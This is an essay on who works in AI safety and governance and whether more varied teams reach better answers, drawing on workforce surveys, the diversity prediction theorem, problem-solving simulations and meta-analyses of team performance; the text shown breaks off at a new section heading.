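# Including underrepresented perspectives in AI safety research and policy while keeping contributions competent

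## Who works on AI safety and governance, and who is missing

AI safety research is the technical study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend and do not cause serious harm. Much of it is called alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intended. Related work includes interpretability (working out what happens inside a trained model) and evaluations (testing what a model can do and how it behaves). AI governance is work on laws, standards, company policies and international agreements for AI, and the research behind them. Few people work in either field relative to the number affected by the results, and they tend to be similar in gender, country, training and outlook. It is hard to establish exactly who is missing because nobody keeps a register of the field.

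### Underrepresented compared with whom

A group is underrepresented in a field when its share of the field is well below its share of some comparison population, so the size of the gap depends on which population is chosen. *AI's Missing Link* (2024), a data brief from the Berlin think tank Interface, reports that women make up 22% of AI professionals worldwide. Half the world's people are women, so the gap is 28 percentage points when measured against the world population. Women are 35% of science graduates according to the United Nations (2026), which makes the gap 13 points by that comparison, and it would probably be smaller still against computer science graduates alone. The gap can be larger when measured against the people whom AI affects. *Gender Parity in the Intelligent Age* (2025), a World Economic Forum paper written with LinkedIn, includes American data in which women hold 57%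 of the jobs that generative AI is likely to disrupt, a gap of 35 points.

Each comparison supports a different complaint. A shortfall relative to graduates suggests problems with hiring and working conditions in the field. A shortfall relative to the whole population may begin in schools, long before anyone applies for an AI job. The complaint about a shortfall relative to the people affected is mostly about who ought to have a say, which does not depend on how many of them could do the research.

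"Diversity" has a similar problem, since people use it to mean at least three things. Demographic diversity is variety in gender, ethnicity, nationality, age or class, and a safety team increases it by hiring its first Nigerian researcher. Cognitive diversity is variety in the methods, models and information that people bring to a problem, as when a game theorist joins a team of machine learning engineers. Viewpoint diversity is variety in beliefs and values, including political ones and views on which risks matter, as when a team hires its first conservative. These three kinds overlap only loosely. For example, the Nigerian researcher may have earned a doctorate at the same Californian laboratory as everyone else on the team and agree with them about nearly everything.

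### What a 2024 survey found among alignment researchers

The most detailed data on alignment researchers are more than two years old, and no fuller survey seems to have replaced them. In 2024 AE Studio, a for-profit company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 technical alignment researchers and, separately, about 250 members of the effective altruism movement. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on two online forums these communities use. The questionnaire took about 15 minutes and covered demographics, personality, moral values and opinions about the field. AE Studio gave $40 to charity for each eligible respondent.

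Men outnumbered women by almost nine to one among the alignment researchers in AE Studio's sample. When AE Studio split the sample by length of experience, the ratio was about five to one at one cut-off and eight or nine to one at the others. Most respondents were under 30. About 55% called themselves politically progressive to some extent. Four people called themselves conservative, a far smaller share than among voters in the countries where the field is concentrated.

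More than 55% agreed that alignment should be more multidisciplinary, although respondents had expected their colleagues to be lukewarm. In free-text answers, they suggested drawing on cognitive psychology, neuroscience, game theory, behavioural science, law, sociology and philosophy. One complained that computer scientists who know little about human nature dominate the field. AE Studio noted that there were few practical proposals for changing this.

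Women were also slightly less likely than men to see alignment as a matter of controlling AI systems rather than coexisting with them, more likely to want other disciplines involved, and slightly less likely to think that an alignment researcher needs a background in computer science, mathematics, physics or engineering. AE Studio took this as a reason to recruit more well-qualified women. The recommendation may be right, but with nine men to every woman, the sample of 125 included only a dozen or so women, too few to tell us much about how women in the field think. Loosely related evidence comes from a larger group, the 719 people who applied in 2024 to MATS, a mentored research programme for newcomers. Among them, interest in interpretability leaned most heavily male and interest in governance most heavily female.

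One community member, who had abandoned the questionnaire, doubted that the sample was worth much. The member expected the respondents to be people who put a low value on their time, mostly junior and often without a full job in the field, and expected the "leaders" among them to run small, informal organizations. The member also thought a little-known company would struggle to get candid answers from anyone else. AE Studio replied that the respondents included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and METR, that around 80% were receiving funding for their work, and that around 75% had been doing it for more than a year. It added that $40 for 15 minutes amounts to $160 an hour, though the money was for charity.

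This is a fairly good reply to the charge that the respondents were hobbyists. It is weaker on self-selection, because a single respondent is enough to put a laboratory on the list, and nobody can calculate a response rate without knowing how many alignment researchers there are. A moderately skewed sample would not overturn a ratio of nine to one, but the finer results, such as the exact share of progressives, are much less reliable. The survey covered only technical researchers, so it can't support claims about people who work on governance.

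### Effective altruism as a partial proxy

Data on who works in AI safety are poor, so people often use data about effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Many of the field's recruits and much of its money have come from this movement. The research organisation Rethink Priorities has surveyed the movement for years, and the 2024 EA Survey had 2,078 respondents. Of those who answered each question, 68.8% were men and 26.3% were women, 75% were white, and the average age was 32. About 70% leaned left, 4.5% leaned right, and another 7.3% called themselves libertarian.

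These shares have changed slowly. Men made up 75.9% of respondents in 2014 and 66.2% in 2022, before their share rose slightly in 2024. The white share has fallen more steadily, from 83.4% in 2018. All of these figures should be read with some caution, because the number of people answering the gender question fell from 3,245 in 2022 to 1,916 in 2024, and Rethink Priorities says it cannot tell how well its respondents represent the movement. It suspects that less engaged members are less likely to take part.

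Surveys of effective altruists describe the AI safety field poorly, even when they are well done. When AE Studio put the same questions to both groups, it found about two men for each woman among effective altruists and nearly nine among alignment researchers. It also found that 80% of the effective altruists were progressive, compared with 55% of the alignment researchers. Most effective altruists in that sample were over 30, and they rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk. The EA Survey may help explain why the safety field is more male than the movement it recruits from. Within the movement, men more often choose research careers, while women more often go into building organisations, community work and communication, so a field that recruits researchers from it will draw disproportionately on men.

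### How many AI professionals are women

Far larger datasets cover AI as a whole, but they give conflicting figures. UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, circulated two different figures in 2026. Its *AI & Gender Equality*, a page on its work in Asia and the Pacific, reports that women make up 30% of the world's AI professionals and 16% of those in AI research roles. The agency repeated both numbers in New Delhi in February, according to The New Indian Express' *Women hold just 16% of AI research roles globally, notes UN Women*. In September, its Gender Snapshot 2026 put women at only 22% of AI professionals, according to Business Standard's *Women leadership gap a key hurdle in development goals*. That is eight percentage points below the figure the agency gave seven months earlier.

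The estimate that women hold 22% of AI-related jobs very probably comes from Interface's brief of October 2024. Europa Press' *Las mujeres representan el 22% de los puestos de trabajo relacionados con la IA* takes both that estimate and women's share of senior management posts in AI, under 14%, from a UN Women report, and Interface gives the same two figures.

Interface started from 659 million professional profiles compiled by the data company Revelio Labs. It kept anyone who had ever held a job with a title such as "machine learning", or whose profile had at least one of 11 skills such as deep learning or TensorFlow, a programming library. That left 1,587,621 people, 63% of whom qualified only through a skill. In about half of the skill matches, Revelio's software had predicted the skill rather than read it from the profile. Revelio also guessed each person's gender from their first name.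 When Interface checked a random 100 of the people selected, it could not confirm that 16 were AI professionals, perhaps in part because some had since edited or deleted their profiles. The 22% therefore describes a broad and somewhat imprecise population, which can include people who only took an online course and listed it as well as engineers who train models full time.

The 30% is harder to trace because UN Women names no source for it. LinkedIn is a plausible source, since UN Women uses its data elsewhere on the same page. In a paper based on LinkedIn profiles, the World Economic Forum reports that the gender gap in AI talent narrowed in 74 of 75 economies between 2018 and 2025, and it suspects that women underreport their AI skills. But the same paper also reports that women make up nearly a third of people in technology generally, so the 30% could easily be a technology figure that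 was mislabeled as an AI figure when one document borrowed from another.

According to the United Nations, Secretary-General António Guterres gave a third figure in February 2026, saying that women were 26% of the data and AI workforce. The consultancy Deloitte attributes a 26% figure to a 2020 World Economic Forum report, and credits Stanford's 2021 AI Index with the finding that women were 16% of tenure-track faculty working on AI. The match could be a coincidence, but if the UN's numbers come from these sources, "AI research roles" means tenure-track faculty positions, and both figures are at least five years old.

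The gap between 22% and 30% most likely comes from applying two different definitions of an AI professional to different profiles, and is not evidence of change over time. WomenTech Network, which collects such statistics, points out that every headline percentage covers a different population. None of these populations is the AI safety workforce. The closest match may be the LinkedIn data cited by the network on people hired in the United States in 2025 as "member of technical staff", the title that several leading AI companies give to researchers and engineers. Women were 18% of those hires, still well above the roughly one in ten that AE Studio found in alignment.

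There is less data on ethnicity. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that Black employees were under 5% of staff at Microsoft, Google and Facebook between 2018 and 2020, compared with about 13% of the American population. Those figures cover whole companies rather than their AI teams, and the study warns that such data are getting scarcer as American firms drop their diversity programmes.

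### Where the jobs and the money are

Nobody seems to publish counts of AI safety researchers or grants by country. Respondents to AE Studio's survey who named an employer listed about two dozen organisations. Of those with a fixed address, nearly all are in the United States, with a few in Britain, Canada and continental Europe. Open Philanthropy, as it was then called, which AE Studio singled out as the key funder, is also American. This evidence is thin. It comes from English-language forums and would miss a safety group in Beijing or São Paulo whose members never visit them.

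AI jobs in general are clustered in certain cities. Interface counts nearly 25 AI professionals per 1,000 workers in San Jose, California, more than twice the rate in San Francisco or Seattle, which rank next. Only three of the top 25 cities are in the European Union. Bengaluru, India, ranks sixth, so the leading cities are not all Western. The World Economic Forum shows that investment in AI companies has gone overwhelmingly to North America over the past decade.

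AI patents are distributed very differently. East Asia and the Pacific account for 77% of those granted, most of them Chinese, while North America has 20% and Europe 2%. Sub-Saharan Africa, with some 15% of the world's people, has 0.1%, and Southern Asia, with about a quarter, has 0.2%. The term "Global South" can obscure these differences. It usually means the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, and some definitions include both China and Kenya. Chinese nationals are an estimated quarter or more of the world's AI talent, and most of them work in China's own AI industry, whereas Kenya has no industry of that size for its researchers to join. If Chinese researchers are absent from safety work in London or Berkeley, the likely reasons are politics, language and good jobs at home.

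Countries missing from the field also tend to be poorly covered by the data about it. Revelio's profiles cover 94% of the American labour force but 11% of India's, 7% of Nigeria's, 4% of China's and under 1% of Ethiopia's. Interface assumes that AI specialists tend to have online profiles, which is reasonable for Bengaluru but less certain for China, where professionals may use other sites.

### Why the field looks like this

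The most common explanation is that too few women, or too few people from a given country, study the relevant subjects. This must be partly true, since employers can only hire from the graduates available. Differences between countries offer some support. By Interface's count, women are over 40% of AI professionals in Latvia and about 20% in Germany. Women were also half of all scientific personnel in Latvia in 2020, which Interface traces partly to Soviet-era encouragement of women in science. Yet McKinsey's *Women in tech and AI in Europe* compared the 27 EU countries and found no link between women's share of science and engineering graduates and their share of the workforce. Between 2022 and 2025, women's graduation rates in these subjects rose while their share of technology jobs fell. Science and engineering is a broad category, so these figures could mask a shortage specific to computing.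 Still, the McKinsey comparison casts serious doubt on the idea that more graduates alone would fix the imbalance.

Location may also keep people out. Someone who wants to work in safety will often have to move to one of a few expensive cities, and a foreigner needs a visa to do so. The Biden administration's 2023 order on AI told agencies to streamline visas for AI specialists, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The burden may also differ between men and women. India is the largest source of foreign AI professionals in the European Union, with 12.1% of them, but only the fourth largest among women. Indian women may find it harder to move abroad, or there may be fewer of them in Indian AI to begin with. Interface leaves the question open. Neither dataset shows how many people visa refusals have kept out of AI safety.

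A related worry is that newcomers may have to spend months on a research project before anyone will pay them, which would favor people with savings or well-off parents. This is plausible, and it would most affect people from poorer countries, but there is almost no direct evidence for it. About a fifth of AE Studio's respondents had no funding for their alignment work when surveyed, but the published results do not show whether they were living on family money, working another job or between grants.

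The case that networks are a cause is somewhat stronger. People hear about a small field from friends, student groups and forums, which start wherever the first members happened to be. Among respondents to the 2024 EA Survey who named a university, nearly 30% had attended one of the world's top 25 and almost 80% one of the top 200, with Oxford, Cambridge and Harvard the most common. Rethink Priorities thinks this is at least partly because of where the movement did its outreach. It could also reflect who finds the ideas appealing, and the survey data can't separate the two explanations. But organisers choose where to do outreach, so this is one of the easier causes to act on.

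Lastly, people may join and then leave. In the EA Survey, recent joiners include more women than people who joined long ago. This could mean that recruitment has improved or that women drop out faster, and one year's data would look the same either way. The study by Abdulsalam and colleagues is the most direct attempt to examine working life in AI. Five affinity groups, including Women in Machine Learning and Black in AI, ran it as a pilot between November 2023 and March 2024. Of the 1,260 people who began the questionnaire, 796 completed it.

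Two thirds of respondents had never thought about leaving their employer for reasons to do with diversity and inclusion, while 19% (152 people) had thought about it at least several times a year. Women and people of other minority genders made up 77% of those 152 and 70% of the whole sample, a difference that just misses the usual threshold of statistical significance (p = 0.058). Respondents with a disability or chronic condition did think about leaving significantly more often than others, and 46% of the 92 who reported one did not feel comfortable discussing their difficulties with their employer. Nearly half of all respondents (384 people) reported microaggressions, meaning small slights tied to their membership of a group. Women, sexual minorities and disabled people were overrepresented among those 384.

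The study has weaknesses as evidence on retention. The affinity groups recruited largely through their own mailing lists and at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, so 61% of respondents were women, and people with a grievance had more reason to take part. More importantly, respondents had to have a current or recent AI employer, which excluded anyone who had left the field more than a year earlier. Those people's reasons for leaving would be the most useful to know. Thinking about leaving is also much more common than actually leaving.

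Retention cannot fully explain why women are underrepresented in AI jobs, because the gap already exists at hiring. According to LinkedIn figures cited by WomenTech Network, women were 26% of new hires into American AI jobs in 2025, compared with 50% of new hires into other jobs.

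## When a more varied group reaches better answers

The imbalances among people who work on AI safety could be unfair without harming the research. Those who think the research suffers too usually argue that people from different backgrounds think differently, and that different thinking corrects a group's errors. If both premises are true, a more varied group will judge better than a uniform one.

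How much people's backgrounds shape their thinking is an empirical question, and the answer seems to vary a lot with the task. Whether different thinking corrects errors can partly be worked out with arithmetic, which gives a precise answer under certain conditions. It is better to start with the arithmetic because it shows how people would have to differ for a more varied group to reach better answers.

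### How different estimates offset one another

Suppose three researchers estimate what share of a set of test problems a new AI model will solve. They say 60%, 62% and 64%, and the model then solves 50%. The group's average estimate is 62%, which is off by 12 points. Statisticians usually square such errors, which makes large misses count for more. The group's squared error is 144.

The economist Scott Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, gives the name "diversity prediction theorem" to an equation that breaks this number down:

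squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − variance of their estimates

The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from the group's own average, so it measures how much the members disagree. The proof uses t for the true value, m for the group's average and x for one member's estimate. That member's error, x − t, is the sum of (x − m) and (m − t). Squaring it gives (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − t) + (m − t)². When this is averaged over all members, the middle term disappears because the differences x − m add up to zero. The average squared error therefore equals the variance plus the squared error of the group's average, and subtracting the variance from both sides gives the theorem.

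The three researchers have squared errors of 100, 144 and 196, which average about 146.7. Their variance is only about 2.7, and subtracting it leaves 144. They agree so closely that pooling their estimates gains them almost nothing. What happens when a fourth person joins depends on what that person says:

| Newcomer's estimate | Newcomer's squared error | Average squared error of members | Variance | Group's squared error |
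|---|---|---|---|---|
| No newcomer | – | 146.7 | 2.7 | 144 |
| 30 | 400 | 210 | 194 | 16 |
| 50 | 0 | 110 | 29 | 81 |
| 63 | 169 | 152.3 | 2.2 | 150.1 |
| 100 | 2,500 | 735 | 272.8 | 462.3 |

The newcomer who says 30 is less accurate than anyone already in the group but cuts the group's error to 16. Someone who knew the right answer would have reduced the error less, because one correct estimate among four moves the average only a quarter of the way to the right answer. The newcomer who says 63 is more accurate than the researcher who said 64 but slightly increases the group's error. The newcomer who says 100 makes the group the most varied in the table and also the least accurate.

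More generally, a newcomer to a group of n people makes the group's average more accurate by erring in the same direction as that average but by less, or by erring in the opposite direction by less than 2n + 1 times as much. The second range is wide when the group is badly wrong, and in the example it includes every possible percentage below 50. It narrows as the group gets closer to the truth. If the three researchers had said 51, 52 and 53, the squared error of their average would have been 4, and adding the newcomer who says 30 would have raised it to about 12.

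Page also gives a real case, in which seven analysts predicted when a dozen players would be chosen in the 2005 draft of America's National Football League. The analysts' squared errors averaged 137.3 and the variance of their predictions was 102.9, so the averaged prediction had a squared error of 34.4, compared with 75 for the best analyst. The squared error of a group's average estimate can never exceed the average squared error of its members, but the average estimate beats the best member only some of the time.

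Page concludes from the equation that "Diversity matters just as much as individual ability". The two terms do carry equal weight, but the conclusion is misleading as advice on whom to recruit, since adding a person usually changes both terms at once. The newcomer who says 100 adds about 270 to the variance and about 588 to the average error. Nobody knows the true value when the group decides whom to admit, so nobody can be sure whether the person who says 30 or the person who says 100 would improve its answer. The group needs some other reason to expect a newcomer's errors to run opposite to its own, such as a record of past forecasts. Coming from a different country may be such a reason for some questions, but it is weak evidence for most.

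### Why twenty similar experts may be worth two

Close agreement can mean that everyone is right, or that everyone learned from the same teachers and reads the same forums. In the second case their errors rise and fall together, and adding more of the same people does little good. A standard formula gives the size of the effect. Take n experts who are equally accurate and have no systematic bias, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two of them, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. The average of their estimates is then as precise as the average of

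n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

experts with unrelated errors. With 20 experts and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 20/10.5, or about 1.9. A twenty-first expert of the same kind adds about 0.004. However many join, the total never goes above 1/r, which is 2 in this case. If the correlation were only 0.1, the same 20 people would carry the information of about seven.

Suppose the twenty-first expert is just as accurate as each of the others but makes errors unrelated to theirs. Adding that person can raise the total from 1.9 to 2.9, but only if the group gives the newcomer's estimate about a third of the weight. If the group weights all 21 estimates equally, the total rises only to about 2.1, a small part of the possible gain, because the 20 similar experts outweigh the different one.

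AI developers often pay people to label examples, such as posts that are or are not hateful, and train a model on the labels. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, the philosophers Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) point out that developers commonly settle disagreements by majority vote, which discards the minority's judgement even when the minority knows most. They link such practices to models that wrongly label posts in African American English as toxic or fail to recognise homophobic posts. They also note that the vote hides how much the labellers disagreed. If people disagree a lot about some kind of post, anyone who relies on the model should be less confident in how it handles that kind.

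There seems to be no published estimate of r for AI safety researchers, so 0.5 is only an illustration. The field recruits heavily through a few universities and online communities, so a correlation well above zero would not be surprising. But the correlation will differ from question to question. Researchers who share an outlook on how quickly AI will progress may still make unrelated mistakes when they debug code.

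### Whether diversity can beat ability

Averages suit questions that have a number for an answer. Much research is instead a search for something that works, such as a proof or a training method, and a team can build on its best idea and drop the others. Hong and Page (2004) made the best-known claim about diversity in such searches in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, and Page later summarised the claim as "diversity trumps ability". In their simulation, a team drawn at random from a large pool of solvers did better than a team of the best individual solvers.

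The philosophers Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the simulation in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). It has a loop of 2,000 points, each standing for a possible answer to a problem. Each point has a random height between 1 and 100, which stands for the quality of the answer. A solver is a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 12, so there are 1,320 possible solvers. From any starting point, a solver tries its steps in turn, moves whenever a step leads to a higher point, and stops when none does. The solvers in a team of nine take turns, each starting where the previous one stopped, until none can find a higher point.

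Over 1,000 random landscapes, the random teams reached an average height of 94.82 and the teams of top performers 92.53. The random teams won 97.6% of the time, though by only about 2% on average. They won because the top performers were too alike. On one landscape, all nine top performers used steps of 4 and 12, so when one got stuck, the others usually did too.

This result has travelled a long way. Grim and colleagues list uses of it in a brief to the United States Supreme Court about university admissions, in support of a diversity requirement at the University of California, Los Angeles, and in papers arguing that science would gain from more members of underrepresented groups. Much of its authority comes from a theorem that Hong and Page published alongside the simulation. Page explains its conditions in plain terms:

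- The problem is hard enough that no single solver always finds the best answer.
- All the solvers are competent, in the sense that each gets stuck in only a limited number of places.
- For every answer short of the best one, somebody in the pool can find an improvement.
- The pool is large, and each team has more than a handful of members.

Under these conditions, a randomly chosen team almost always beats a team of the best individuals. Because the theorem requires team members to be competent, it does not imply that diversity can replace relevant skill. Page says that nobody should expect anthropologists and economists to achieve cold fusion in a physics laboratory.

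The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), attacked both the theorem and the simulation. She found that the theorem fails if two different answers can be equally good, and argued that the repaired version is trivial. In her example, six solvers can always find the best answer if they all work together. A team chosen by throwing a die 50 times will almost certainly include all six, so it will succeed. A team made up of the 50 best solvers from 10,000 throws will almost certainly be 50 copies of the single best one, who sometimes fails, and in the theorem copies of a solver do no better together than one alone. The random team wins because it includes the best solver and the other five. This is unlike an employer picking 50 people from a pile of applications, because the pile doesn't contain thousands of copies of each applicant.

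Thompson argued that the random teams in Hong and Page's simulation succeeded because of randomness, which often improves computer algorithms, and that diversity had nothing to do with it. When she built teams to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, replied that the problem was how diversity was measured. Hong and Page's measure compares two solvers position by position, so it treats the lists (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different even though they contain the same steps. A more sensible measure counts how many different steps a team's members have in total. When Grim and colleagues built teams to cover as many steps as possible, those teams clearly beat the random ones, which they could not have done if randomness were the cause. Kuehn (2017),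 in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, went further and called Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but credited her with drawing attention to the role of random selection.

Singer makes the stronger argument about the simulation. Kuehn's verdict on the theorem seems too harsh. The repaired theorem is valid, but it assumes that someone in the pool can always improve on an imperfect answer. For a particular group of people, most of what we would want to know is whether that assumption is true.

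### When the experts win

A more damaging objection is that "ability" in the original simulation doesn't represent real expertise. The height of each point in a landscape is unrelated to the height of its neighbours, so a solver that does well on one landscape has no particular advantage on the next. Grim and colleagues say that the top performers are better described as lucky. Real experts, by contrast, can apply what they learned on one problem to another.

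To represent expertise, they made the landscapes smoother, so that nearby points had similar heights and a solver could climb a slope step by step. They set random heights at only some of the points and drew straight lines between them. The "smoothing factor" is the average distance between the points they set. Smoothing made skill on one landscape carry over to another. In an earlier version of the paper, *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, the correlation between a solver's scores on two landscapes rose from 0.16 without smoothing to 0.89 at a factor of 1 and 0.96 at a factor of 2. Random teams still won at low smoothing factors, but above a factor of 4 the best performers won by a small margin. At a factor of 6, the top performers scored 0.760 and the random team 0.756.

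At a factor of 8, random teams regained the advantage when solvers could draw their steps from a range of 1 to 24 instead of 1 to 12. Grim and colleagues interpret a larger range as representing a problem that people can attack with many different methods, most of which a few similar experts will leave untried. Results also depend on how the team works. Under the rule Grim and colleagues call a tournament, all members search at the same time and then restart from the best point anyone has found. Mixed teams did best under this rule, and the most successful teams of nine had three or four experts and the rest random solvers.

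These numbers do not justify a hiring policy. Reijula and Kuorikoski analysed Hong and Page's models in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when it does. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue for replacing single powerful AI models with varied teams of AI agents, and write that Hong and Page proved that varied groups can be expected to outperform experts on sufficiently difficult problems. The 2019 paper by Grim and colleagues, which Singer co-wrote, does not support a claim that strong.

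The simulations suggest that it is useful to ask how far skill at one problem in a piece of work carries over to the next. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (2012) summarises research in which diversity tends to matter more than individual ability when a group has to estimate a quantity, while ability tends to matter more in hard technical and mathematical problems. Most AI safety projects involve some of each. Interpretability research probably resembles the technical problems, at least once researchers have settled on a method. Forecasting how governments will respond to a new AI system looks more like estimation, so a team doing it has more to gain from people who start with different information.

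### Keeping a minority view alive

A group can start with plenty of disagreement and lose it too early. *Landscapes and Bandits* (Huang, 2023) describes a model that the philosopher Kevin Zollman used to study this in 2007. In the model, doctors choose between two treatments, one slightly better than the other. Each doctor uses the treatment that currently looks better, sees how the patient does, and updates their beliefs based on that result and the results of any colleagues they are in contact with.

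In Zollman's simulations, doctors who all saw each other's results were less likely to settle on the better treatment than doctors in groups with fewer links, though they decided faster. This is because the better treatment may fail by chance in its first few patients. In a fully connected group, every doctor then hears about the failures and switches, so nobody collects the evidence that would have corrected the mistake. With fewer links, some doctors don't hear the bad news for a while. They keep using the better treatment and can eventually persuade the others with their results.

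Singer and Garzino Demo use research on the cause of stomach ulcers as a real example. For decades researchers had two explanations, excess acid and bacterial infection. Early studies seemed to favour acid, and an influential 1954 study appeared to rule out bacteria. Most of the field then dropped the bacterial explanation, but a few researchers kept working on it, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published strong evidence that bacteria were responsible. The story fits Zollman's model well. But people tell it because the dissenters turned out to be right, and a field that protects minority views will also spend money on many that turn out to be wrong.

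Slower communication is most likely to be worth the delay when a problem is hard. *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* (2024) cites several studies in which groups did better with fewer links between members, especially on complex tasks. In simulations from *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019), groups did best in the long run when people with similar knowledge worked close together, because each cluster kept its own ideas and the network as a whole stayed varied. But it was better to mix people of different abilities locally.

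If this carries over to AI safety, moving every promising researcher to London or the San Francisco Bay Area could reduce the variety that made them worth recruiting. A group in Nairobi or São Paulo that pursues its own questions for a few years before publishing might contribute more independent evidence than the same people would as new members of an established team. But a separate group needs good mentors and computing resources where it is. Isolated researchers may also repeat mistakes that others have already made, a risk these models leave out.

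### Whether background brings different thinking

So far "diversity" has meant cognitive diversity, but the argument for a more varied field also depends on a link between people's backgrounds and how they think. Page treats identity and cognitive diversity as distinct but often correlated, since people's ways of seeing a problem come from training and experience, and experience differs with identity. The strength of the correlation depends on the subject. Someone who grew up in Lagos probably knows things about how Nigerians use a chatbot that a Californian does not, but there is much less reason to expect the two to have different ideas about optimisation algorithms.

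Fazelpour and Fleisher review research on two pathways by which social differences, such as those in discipline, gender or ethnicity, can help a group. One is the cognitive pathway, in which people with different backgrounds bring different knowledge, skills and ways of framing a problem. This widens the group's resources and makes its errors less correlated. In their example, members of a team labelling conversations between patients and a medical chatbot may draw on different medical knowledge and different experience of being a patient. They expect the pathway to matter most for tasks that are complex, uncertain or need knowledge of a particular situation, and to matter little for routine ones. Some philosophers make a stronger claim, known as standpoint theory, that marginalised groups can be better placed than others to understand their own circumstances.

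The other pathway is information elaboration, which concerns how well members share and examine what they know. People in a socially uniform group tend to assume that the others know and think what they do, so they leave useful information unsaid. They may also keep doubts to themselves to fit in. People in a mixed group are more likely to expect disagreement, so they think their case through and share more. This can improve the group's judgement even if the new member has no unusual knowledge.

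Fazelpour and Fleisher acknowledge that mixed groups also have drawbacks. Members from different cultures and disciplines may misunderstand one another, and discussion can take more effort. Whether the group benefits depends on who talks to whom and on whether the organisation treats members as equals and values their differences. These conditions are hard to meet, and there is only weak evidence from working teams that the pathway operates as described. A meta-analysis combining many studies even found that ethnically diverse teams exchanged, discussed and integrated information slightly less than uniform ones.

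A model by Sina Fazelpour and Daniel Steel shows how the second pathway could work in principle. They adapted Zollman's set-up by dividing the members into two social groups and assuming that people trust evidence from the other group less and feel less pressure to agree with that group. Everyone in the model reasons in the same way, so any benefit must come from the social division. Huang reports that the divided groups were more likely to reach the truth under certain conditions, because lower trust and less conformity made members slower to agree.

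Huang then combined the trust part of this model with the landscape search of Grim and colleagues, so that members could differ in both their methods and their social group. Demographic diversity helped most when everyone used the same methods, and helped less as their methods became more varied. This suggests that social variety would add the most in a field where most people have similar technical training. But the result depends on an assumption the model cannot test, that people trust members of the other social group less. The benefit also comes from partly discounting what outsiders say, which is unpleasant and puts the outsiders at a disadvantage.

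A group that mainly wants disagreement can also look for it directly. Fazelpour and Fleisher point out that people who actually disagree expect reasons from one another, search for evidence on their own side and look hard for flaws in the other side's case. Groups that argue this way do better on the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Social diversity may make such disagreement more likely, but a group can have either without the other. In AE Studio's survey, for instance, the differences of opinion between male and female alignment researchers were mostly slight. A safety team worried that it takes too much for granted might do better to invite an informed critic of its approach, whatever that person's gender or nationality.

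### How diverse teams perform

Many popular claims about diverse teams rest on the wrong comparison. Persuasion's *Diversity Won't Make Your Company More (Or Less) Productive* traces one of them to the company Cloverpop, which reported that teams with a mix of genders, locations and ages made better decisions than individuals 87% of the time. People often repeat the figure as though it compared diverse teams with uniform ones. Uniform teams might beat individuals just as often, so the figure is not evidence that diversity helps.

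*The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) is the largest recent attempt at a like-for-like comparison. This meta-analysis covers 615 reports and 2,638 results, from many countries and in several languages. It separately examines demographic diversity, job-related diversity (such as differences in function or education) and cognitive diversity. It is a registered report, meaning a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers knew the results, which left them less room to choose a flattering analysis.

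All three kinds of diversity had a positive average correlation with team performance, but each correlation was below 0.1. Even a correlation of 0.1 would mean that diversity accounts for 1% of the variation in performance between teams. The more diverse of two randomly chosen teams would then do better about 53% of the time, assuming that both measures follow a bell curve. Earlier meta-analyses had also found weak average effects, as Wallrich and colleagues note, but many had not separated situations where diversity should help from those where it might do harm.

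Wallrich and colleagues found somewhat more positive correlations between team diversity and performance for complex tasks and for creative or innovative work, roughly as the theory predicts. Correlations were also more positive in less hierarchical and less collectivist cultures. Few of these differences were large. How long a team had worked together and how much its members depended on one another made no substantial difference.

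These results count equally against the claim that a more diverse team will perform noticeably better and the claim that diversity makes teams perform worse. They are indirect evidence for AI safety, since the studies cover many kinds of workplaces and classrooms and few of the teams did anything like alignment research. An average close to zero could also hide benefits in some teams and harm in others. Even so, if the simple version of the argument were right, cognitive diversity should show a clear advantage on average, and it does not.

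Evidence from science looks more favourable, at least on gender. Yang Yang and colleagues (2022) analysed 6.6 million medical papers published since 2000. Papers by mixed-gender teams were more novel and more highly cited than papers by same-gender teams of equal size, and the advantage grew as the gender balance became more even. The advantage remained when the researchers compared papers by the same scientist in different teams, so it does not arise simply because better scientists join mixed teams.

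This is still a correlation. Scientists choose their collaborators and may bring in a wider range of people for more ambitious projects. Citations also measure attention, which is not quite the same as being right. The difference is important in AI safety, where researchers want to know whether their methods will work.

Showing that a team's makeup affects its results requires assigning people to teams, and few experiments have done this outside the laboratory. In one, published in 2013, Sander Hoogendoorn, Hessel Oosterbeek and Mirjam van Praag studied teams of Dutch business students who were starting small companies as part of their degree. The researchers varied the share of women across teams and otherwise assigned students at random. Teams with equal numbers of men and women had higher sales and profits than teams dominated by men. The researchers tested several explanations, including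 complementary skills and better monitoring of one another's work, and found no support for any of them. The experiment is decent evidence that the mix of men and women made a difference in those teams, but without a good explanation of why, it is hard to say whether a team of machine learning researchers would see the same gain.

### When the group ignores what newcomers bring

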